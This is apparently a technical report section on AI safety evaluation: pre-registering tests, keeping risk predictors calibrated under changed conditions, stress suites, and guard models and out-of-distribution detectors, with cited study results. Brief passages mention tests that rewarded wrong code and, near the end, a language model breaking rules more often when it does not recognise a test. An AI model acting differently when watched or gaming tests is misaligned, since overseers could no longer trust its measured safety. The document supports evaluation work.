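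Amendments made before anyone sees the results do little harm. Zhang replaced both failed checks before there were any outcomes. Gringras found that the questions registered as a test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) asked for facts about AI. He added a real sycophancy test in an addendum and kept the original questions as a comparison.

Later amendments need more care, even when they are clearly correct. The first evaluation of Ma and colleagues' larger network reported collisions in 100% of episodes. The simulator was using the same signal for hitting an obstacle and for leaving the arena, and once Ma and colleagues separated the two, the collision rate fell to zero. The correction was necessary, but it removed the worst safety result in the study. In such cases, developers should publish both figures and the reason for the change.

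A correction also has to apply to all the data. In the running example, dropping one episode because of a lagging sensor turned a failure into a pass. Suppose the sensor lagged for 100 of the 800 pairs, and only one of those 100 led to a violation. Dropping all 100 leaves 15 violations in 700 pairs. The chance of at least that many is 0.55%, so the checkpoint fails again.

In Zhang's study, the rules for deciding which rewarded programs were actually wrong went through four signed versions. Each new exception could only reduce the share of wrong programs, and so weaken the claim that the tests rewarded bad code. The share fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%, so the revisions can't have created the finding. Developers could adopt a similar rule for safety tests. Once they have seen the results, they would apply an amendment immediately if it makes the test harder to pass, but only to the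 next test, on new data, if it makes the test easier.

### Adoption so far

Gringras describes pre-registration as "virtually non-existent" in AI safety evaluation. The most detailed proposal for it is PREP-Eval, whose authors include researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Stanford and the European Commission's AI Office. It divides an evaluation into six phases, from setting goals to reviewing the results. Evaluators register the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data, and explain any departures from it in the final report.

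The registration can be public or private. Carro and colleagues prefer public plans partly because they discourage "post-registration", in which evaluators run a study first and then register a plan to match. If reviewers can ask for changes to the plan, evaluators who have already finished the study can't easily make them. For repeated tests during training, the protocol also suggests specifying in advance which tests will track progress and which will judge the final model.

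Carro and colleagues illustrate the protocol with six examples. Five are existing studies that they rewrote to fit it, and the sixth is hypothetical. The examples show that the protocol can describe many kinds of evaluation, but not how often it would catch a misleading analysis or how much work it would take.

Reporting systems mostly cover what happens after a test. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a public tool that combines about 100,000 published results on 635 benchmarks. The paper's framework includes pre-registration, but the tool collects only information that usually appears in published reports, so it leaves commitments made before a test to separate registries. Even the information it does collect is often incomplete, with 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacking at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Without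 those settings, an outsider often couldn't tell whether developers had followed a registered plan.

Government guidance is also at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has a 2026 draft, AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests. Gringras notes that it doesn't require developers to test a model with both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. In his study, the question format changed safety scores by about 5 to 20 points, so developers who can pick the format after seeing both scores can report a much better result.

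## Does calibration survive conditions unlike the training data?

Even a registered test measures calibration in only one set of conditions. Suppose the warehouse robot's predictor gives a 10% risk for 1,000 pairs on a dry floor, and 100 of them lead to a collision. A pipe then leaks, and the floor looks the same to the robot's cameras, but the robot takes longer to brake and 250 of the next 1,000 such pairs lead to a collision. The predictor still outputs 10% because its inputs haven't changed, so it is now badly miscalibrated, although it was calibrated on the dry floor. Anyone who claims that a predictor is calibrated therefore has to say under which conditions.

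Researchers have known for years that calibration can get worse on data unlike the training data. *CALIBER* (2026), which trains language models to give better confidence estimates, cites a 2019 paper by Ovadia and colleagues on this point. Training with its method on mathematics problems also improved calibration on science and trivia questions, but the reliability curves still departed from the diagonal, which represents perfect calibration.

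### What recalibration can repair

New conditions can change four things, which need different repairs:

| What changes | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The robot works near people more often | Reweight old outcomes to match the new mix |
| Dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | Collect new outcomes, and often retrain |
| Base rate | Collisions become more common, but the moments before them look the same | Shift the log-odds of every prediction by one constant |
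| Policy | A new checkpoint drives faster | Run new episodes with the new policy |

If only the mix of inputs changes, each pair keeps its true risk, but a predictor that was right only on average may become miscalibrated, as in the earlier example where fast moves near people became more common. Developers can correct for the new mix by giving more weight to old outcomes from situations that have become more common. This works only if the old data include those situations, so it can't help with ramps if the robot has never driven on one.

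A changed base rate has the simplest repair. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives the example of a safety classifier for social media posts, trained when 20% of posts were unsafe and still in use when 35% are. If b is the old base rate and b′ the new one, the corrected prediction q′ is:

ln[q′/(1 − q′)] = ln[q/(1 − q)] + ln[b′/(1 − b′)] − ln[b/(1 − b)]

In this example, the correction multiplies the odds of every prediction by 2.15, so 10% becomes 19% and 50% becomes 68%. It assumes that unsafe posts look the same as before and are just more common. If people have started posting a new kind of unsafe content, multiplying the odds by a single constant won't fix the predictions.

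The same formula applies to LLaDA-Guard, Lek and colleagues' guard model. They convert its score into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1% of a company's traffic is unsafe, an output of 99% should be corrected to 50%.

Changed dynamics are harder to handle, because old outcomes no longer show what an action will do. Even recalibrating on new outcomes may not be enough. If the floor is wet half the time and the cameras can't detect it, recalibration will raise the 10% prediction to 17.5%, which is too high on the dry floor and too low on the wet one. The robot needs another input, such as a measurement of wheel slip.

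A new policy can change both the situations the robot reaches and what happens after each action, so every checkpoint needs its own episodes.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* also reports Li and Yang's finding that as few as 50 labelled examples from the new conditions can restore most of the lost calibration. That is encouraging for common events, but at a violation rate of 1%, 50 examples have a 61% chance of containing no violations.

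A correction fitted in one set of conditions can make calibration worse in another. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tests a method based on agreement between a model's answers. One version had a low ECE on familiar data, but it did worse than the model's uncorrected token probabilities when it was fitted on some mathematics problems and tested on others.

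### A stress suite

Developers can look for such failures by changing the test conditions on purpose. For the warehouse robot, a suite of these changes, or stressors, might include:

| Stressor | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise, relative to normal variation | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| Delay in sensor readings | 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps |
| Floor friction, relative to normal | 80% | 50% | 20% |
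| Layout | Some shelves moved | New aisles | New building |
| Task | Larger boxes | Unstable loads | Towing a trolley |

Each of the 15 combinations needs its own episodes, violation rates with the filter on and off, Brier and log scores, and reliability curve. With 1,000 episodes for each combination and 1,000 under normal conditions, the suite takes 16,000 episodes. Testing at several severities shows where calibration begins to fail. Xie and colleagues do this for image classifiers by plotting the ECE at each level of image corruption.

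Stressors such as sensor noise have to be applied while the robot is running. Adding noise to a recording afterwards shows how the predictor responds to noisy readings, but the policy chose its actions from clean readings, so the recorded outcomes don't show whether noise causes collisions.

An average over stressors can hide a serious failure. Suppose the severe tests, with 1,000 pairs each, give these results:

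| Stressor | Average predicted risk | Observed violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 8% | 7% |
| Delay | 10% | 8% |
| Low friction | 6% | 16% |
| New building | 10% | 7% |
| Towing a trolley | 12% | 8% |
| Average | 9.2% | 9.2% |

The average predicted and observed rates match exactly, although collisions on the slippery floor were nearly three times as common as predicted. The average absolute gap is four percentage points, which still understates the worst one. Developers should therefore publish every row and apply the acceptance threshold to each stressor separately.

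Real stressors differ just as much. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024), in *Can you trust your Agent?*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, then changed the task in five ways. They counted an episode as safety-critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. They also reran these episodes to see whether stopping the arm early enough would have prevented the fall. Each row covers 100 episodes:

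| Condition | Successes | Safety-critical episodes | Preventable by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 99 | 0 | – |
| Box near the table's edge | 89 | 12 | 11 |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 82 | 30 | 30 |
| Sphere instead of a box | 56 | 36 | 32 |
| Box twice as large in each dimension | 14 | 52 | 51 |
| Moving box | 44 | 68 | 27 |

The success rate is a poor measure of safety here. With the heavy box, the arm succeeded in 82 episodes and had a dangerous fall in 30, so at least 12 successful episodes included a dangerous fall. The clean result in training conditions did not predict these failures.

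### Predicting safety from camera images

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin studied three systems that steer by camera: a simulated racing car that had to stay on its track, a simulated cart that had to keep a pole within six degrees of upright, and a small physical car (a Donkey Car) that had to stay in the right-hand lane. A predictor used recent images to estimate the probability that the system would be safe a given number of steps later. This differs from the probability of no violation before then, because a car that leaves the track and returns in time still counts as safe.

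The researchers compared two designs. A "monolithic" predictor computes a probability directly from recent images, while a "composite" one first forecasts future images, or a compressed version of them, and then classifies the forecast as safe or unsafe. Composite predictors generally did better at long horizons. But even the one with the best F1 score for the racing car classified 36% of unsafe situations as safe when predicting 180 steps ahead.

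During training, the researchers resampled the data so that safe and unsafe examples were equally common, which distorts the base rate. They then tried seven recalibration methods on separate data. The table gives the range of ECEs for eight predictors at the longest horizon, in percentage points:

| System | Horizon | Before recalibration | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 180 steps | 0.4 to 54.7 | 0.02 to 4.7 |
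| Cart and pole | 30 steps | 8.3 to 73.9 | 0.6 to 14.2 |
| Donkey Car | 90 steps | 20.3 to 33.4 | 3.2 to 23.5 |

Across all horizons, recalibration lowered the ECE in 71 of 72 comparisons, but the physical car's predictors often remained poorly calibrated.

Some of these figures are inconsistent with the paper's Brier scores. The ECE can't exceed the square root of the Brier score on the same predictions, so an ECE of 73.9 points requires a Brier score of at least 0.55, but the paper reports 0.19 for that predictor. Some of the recalibrated results have the same problem. The two measures may come from different data or versions of the predictors, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

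The paper also calculates an upper bound on the calibration error at each level of predicted safety:

1. Sort held-out examples by predicted probability and divide them into bins of equal size.
2. Draw a random sample from one bin, allowing repeats, and measure the gap between its average prediction and its share of safe outcomes.
3. Repeat this many times and take roughly the 95th percentile of the gaps as the bound.

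If the bound for a bin is 0.06, a prediction of 0.80 becomes an interval from 0.74 to 0.86. On test data, the bounds covered the measured errors 96% of the time for both simulated systems and 98.5% for the Donkey Car. The average bounds were 0.09 for the racing car, 0.04 for the cart and 0.06 for the Donkey Car. Bounds this wide are of little use for rare violations, because a predicted risk of 1% would become an interval from zero to 5% for the cart and from zero to 10% for the racing car.

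The formal guarantee also covers only the average error of another sample drawn from the same stored bin, not the risk in any one situation or in changed conditions. Each interval's width comes from the bin that the prediction falls into. If the predictor is wrongly confident in an unfamiliar situation, the interval will be as narrow as in a familiar one, although the researchers expect intervals to widen when the car meets something unfamiliar.

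### Adapting without new labels

To handle changed images, Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin tried adjusting the safety evaluator, the part of a composite predictor that estimates safety from a forecast image. For each image, they made several altered copies, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averaged the evaluator's predictions for them. They then changed the evaluator slightly to move this average closer to 0 or 1. This needs no labels because it only favors confident predictions that agree across the copies.

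They tested the method on 500 strongly distorted images for each system, which they labelled by hand. The table gives the share of unsafe images that the evaluator called safe:

| System | Normal images | Distorted images | Distorted, with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing car | 0.4% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
| Donkey Car | 2.7% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

Adaptation clearly helped, especially with the racing car. But the distortion came from the forecasting model, which produces imperfect images even in familiar conditions. The experiment doesn't show what would happen on a new track or in different weather.

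The paper also doesn't show whether calibration survived, because it reports ECE and Brier scores only for ordinary test data. The adaptation could make calibration worse, since it pushes predictions towards 0 or 1 whether or not they are right. If an evaluator correctly gives a 60% chance of safety, raising this to 90% leaves its yes-or-no answer unchanged but makes the probability wrong.

### Treating the unfamiliar as unsafe

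Another approach is to stop relying on the predicted risk when the situation is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) studied filters that use a world model, a learned model that predicts the consequences of actions. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid two regions, but the training data never showed it entering one of them. The world model predicted that a car driving into that region would suddenly reappear somewhere safe. A filter that relies on such predictions will allow the dangerous action.

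To detect this, Seo and colleagues train several models to predict the next state. The models tend to agree on familiar actions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. If the disagreement exceeds a threshold, the filter treats the predicted state as a failure, even if the world model shows it as safe. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, starting from 1,000 random positions:

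| Filter | Failures | Timeouts | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| World model only | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| World model and disagreement | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The new filter halved the failure rate, but it overrode more than a third of the robot's actions. It also depends on a well-chosen threshold. In a simpler driving test, the filter detected 95% of unsafe states at the chosen threshold, but only 43% when the researchers raised it by 0.3.

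They set the threshold using familiar data, so its statistical guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but not how many unfamiliar situations the filter misses. They also assume that no unknown disturbances or visual distractions occur while the robot is running, which excludes much of what a stress suite would test.

### Can a detector notice the change in time?

Some benchmarks test how well detectors recognize unfamiliar conditions. *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro, 2021) creates these conditions by changing the physics of simulated tasks or corrupting what the system observes. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis et al., 2024) reports that leading detectors missed disturbances that were correlated over time.

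Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, provide a set of nine faults with adjustable severity. They tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, with each fault starting a third of the way through a 500-step run. The table gives results for the best detector on six of the faults. AUROC is the chance that a step with the fault gets a higher anomaly score than a normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The delay is the average number of steps before that detector raised an alarm, out of a possible 334:

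| Fault | AUROC | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 0.999 | 0.1 |
| Stuck engine control | 0.919 | 45 |
| Changed dynamics | 0.927 | 297 |
| Gradually changing dynamics | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 323 |
| Changed dynamics only when the main engine fires | 0.636 | 334 |

No detector was best at everything. The one with the highest average AUROC, 0.874, compares each new state with its prediction of what would follow the last action. It had an AUROC of 0.927 for changed dynamics, but its alarm threshold was so high that it usually raised an alarm only near the end of the run. It never raised one for the last fault in the table. Its AUROC for changed dynamics fell to 0.61 when the fault was mild.

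Mittag and colleagues also found that comparing the start of a run with the end can mislead, because one detector's score rose over time even when nothing was wrong. Its average AUROC was 0.90 when they compared steps before and after the fault, but only 0.54 when they compared faulty and normal runs at the same step. A stress test of a risk predictor also needs a comparison with normal episodes at the same step, because the predicted risk may change over a normal episode too.

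The benchmark measures detection but not safety. Haider and colleagues measured both, and found that a detector can do well on detection but poorly on safety. Their three detectors had average AUROCs of about 0.9. But when they counted an alarm as correct only if it came early enough to prevent a fall, the detectors caught between 52% and 65% of preventable falls on average. Their false-alarm rates were above 80%, partly because many unfamiliar situations turned out to be harmless. With the heavy box, the best detector caught only 43% of the falls in time.

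A detector therefore can't replace stress tests of the predictor, but developers can still add the detector's score to each row of the log. If calibration is poor mainly in rows with high scores, they have a reason to ignore the predicted risk when the score is high and use a fallback.

### Unfamiliar conditions for language models

A language-model agent might face conditions unlike its training data when it gets an ordinary request on a computer that someone has set up differently. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) built 45 such tasks. In one, the user asks the agent to clear the YouTube entries from a browser's history. The researchers added other entries, so an agent that deletes the whole history completes the request but destroys data it should have kept.

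They also asked guard models to label individual actions as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best guard, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, labelled 79.9% of 324 actions correctly. It was right on all 49 actions from ordinary tasks, but all 49 were allowed, so this shows only that it raised no false alarms. On the 58 actions from the modified tasks it was right half the time, slightly less often than if it had labelled every one "allowed" (53%).

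A guard called DeAction was 84% accurate on its developers' benchmark but 58% accurate on this one, where it recognized only 21% of unsafe actions. Adding the Gemini guard to a working agent reduced unsafe completions from 17 to 15 of the 45 tasks, a difference that could easily be chance. The guards gave labels instead of probabilities, so these results measure only accuracy. They show that unfamiliar conditions are hard for the guards, but not how calibration changes.

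*CorrectGuard* measures calibration on unfamiliar data by training its models on 12 data sets and testing them on a 13th, repeating this until each data set has been the test set. The models ranked guards' decisions well, but even the best calibrated one was off by about 20 percentage points. Assuming that a guard is always right would have been off by at least 31 points.

The researchers recommend using the ranking rather than the probabilities. They could accept the highest-ranked 24% to 36% of each guard's decisions with an error rate of at most 10%. But they needed the test data's labels to find the cutoff, so someone with unlabelled data from a new source wouldn't know where to set it.

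Lek and colleagues trained LLaDA-Guard on two data sets and compared it with other guards on seven different ones, so it was also tested on unfamiliar data. Its low average ECE on those seven suggests that the training method affects how well calibration carries over to new data. However, an average over seven data sets can hide a bad failure on one of them, just as an average over stressors can hide a bad failure under one stressor.

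A stress suite for guards should cover several kinds of novelty. *UniGuard* (2026) distinguishes new content, such as an unfamiliar type of tool or privacy violation, from a new policy, where a user supplies rules that the guard never saw in training. A guard might handle one and fail on the other, so the suite should report results for each separately.

Adding paraphrases to an evaluation requires no new labels, because a rewritten answer with the same meaning should have the same risk. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) finds that guards' safety scores can vary widely between such versions, especially for smaller models. A large difference proves that at least one score is wrong, but a guard that gives every version the same wrong score would still pass this test.

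### Naming some stressors and hiding others

Developers should list the stressors and severities in the registered plan, or they may report only those that the system survived. If Haider and colleagues had published only their two mildest conditions, the average rate of safety-critical episodes would have been 21% instead of 40%. Mild faults make a policy look safer, but severe faults can also mislead, because they are easier to notice and so make a detector look better.

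But developers can also train for the conditions on a published list. If the test includes floors with half the normal friction, they can add such floors to the training data. This may make the robot safer, but the test then no longer shows how the predictor handles unfamiliar conditions. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that, strictly speaking, a disturbance stops being an unknown unknown as soon as someone defines it.

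An outside evaluator can keep some stressors secret so that developers can't prepare for them. One fair method is to write 20 stressors of varying difficulty and choose ten at random to publish. The evaluator privately registers the other ten, along with their severities and acceptance thresholds, and reveals them after the test. Suppose the observed risk exceeds the predicted risk by an average of one percentage point for the published stressors and eight for the secret ones. Because the published stressors were chosen at random, such a large difference would suggest that developers had prepared for them.

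Secret stressors can be used only once. After the developers have seen them, the evaluator should move them to the public list and write new ones. It also helps to have a second expert check the secret tests beforehand, because developers can't object in advance to a test that is physically impossible or has a faulty collision sensor.

### Conditions that no test includes

Secret stressors cover only the changes the evaluator thought of. Developers can watch for other changes after release with the running evidence score described earlier, which doubles after each violation and falls slightly after each pair without one. This monitoring can limit the harm from an unforeseen change, but it can't prevent the first accidents. If the predicted risk is 1% and the real risk rises to 2%, the score takes about 770 pairs on average to reach the alarm threshold of 20. If the real risk jumps to 10%,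 it takes about 50 pairs, around five of which will have led to violations.

A language model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test, which for the risk predictor amounts to a change of policy between testing and use. Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of cases when the task looks artificial and in 3% of real cases. A predictor that outputs 1% will look perfectly calibrated in every test, including secret ones, but will underestimate the real risk by a factor of three.

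Developers can look for this by replaying the start of real tasks in a sandbox and comparing the violation rate with the rate on similar tasks written for the test. A higher rate on the replayed tasks would suggest that the written ones are too easy to recognize as tests. Equal rates would be weaker evidence that they aren't, because the model might also recognize the sandbox.
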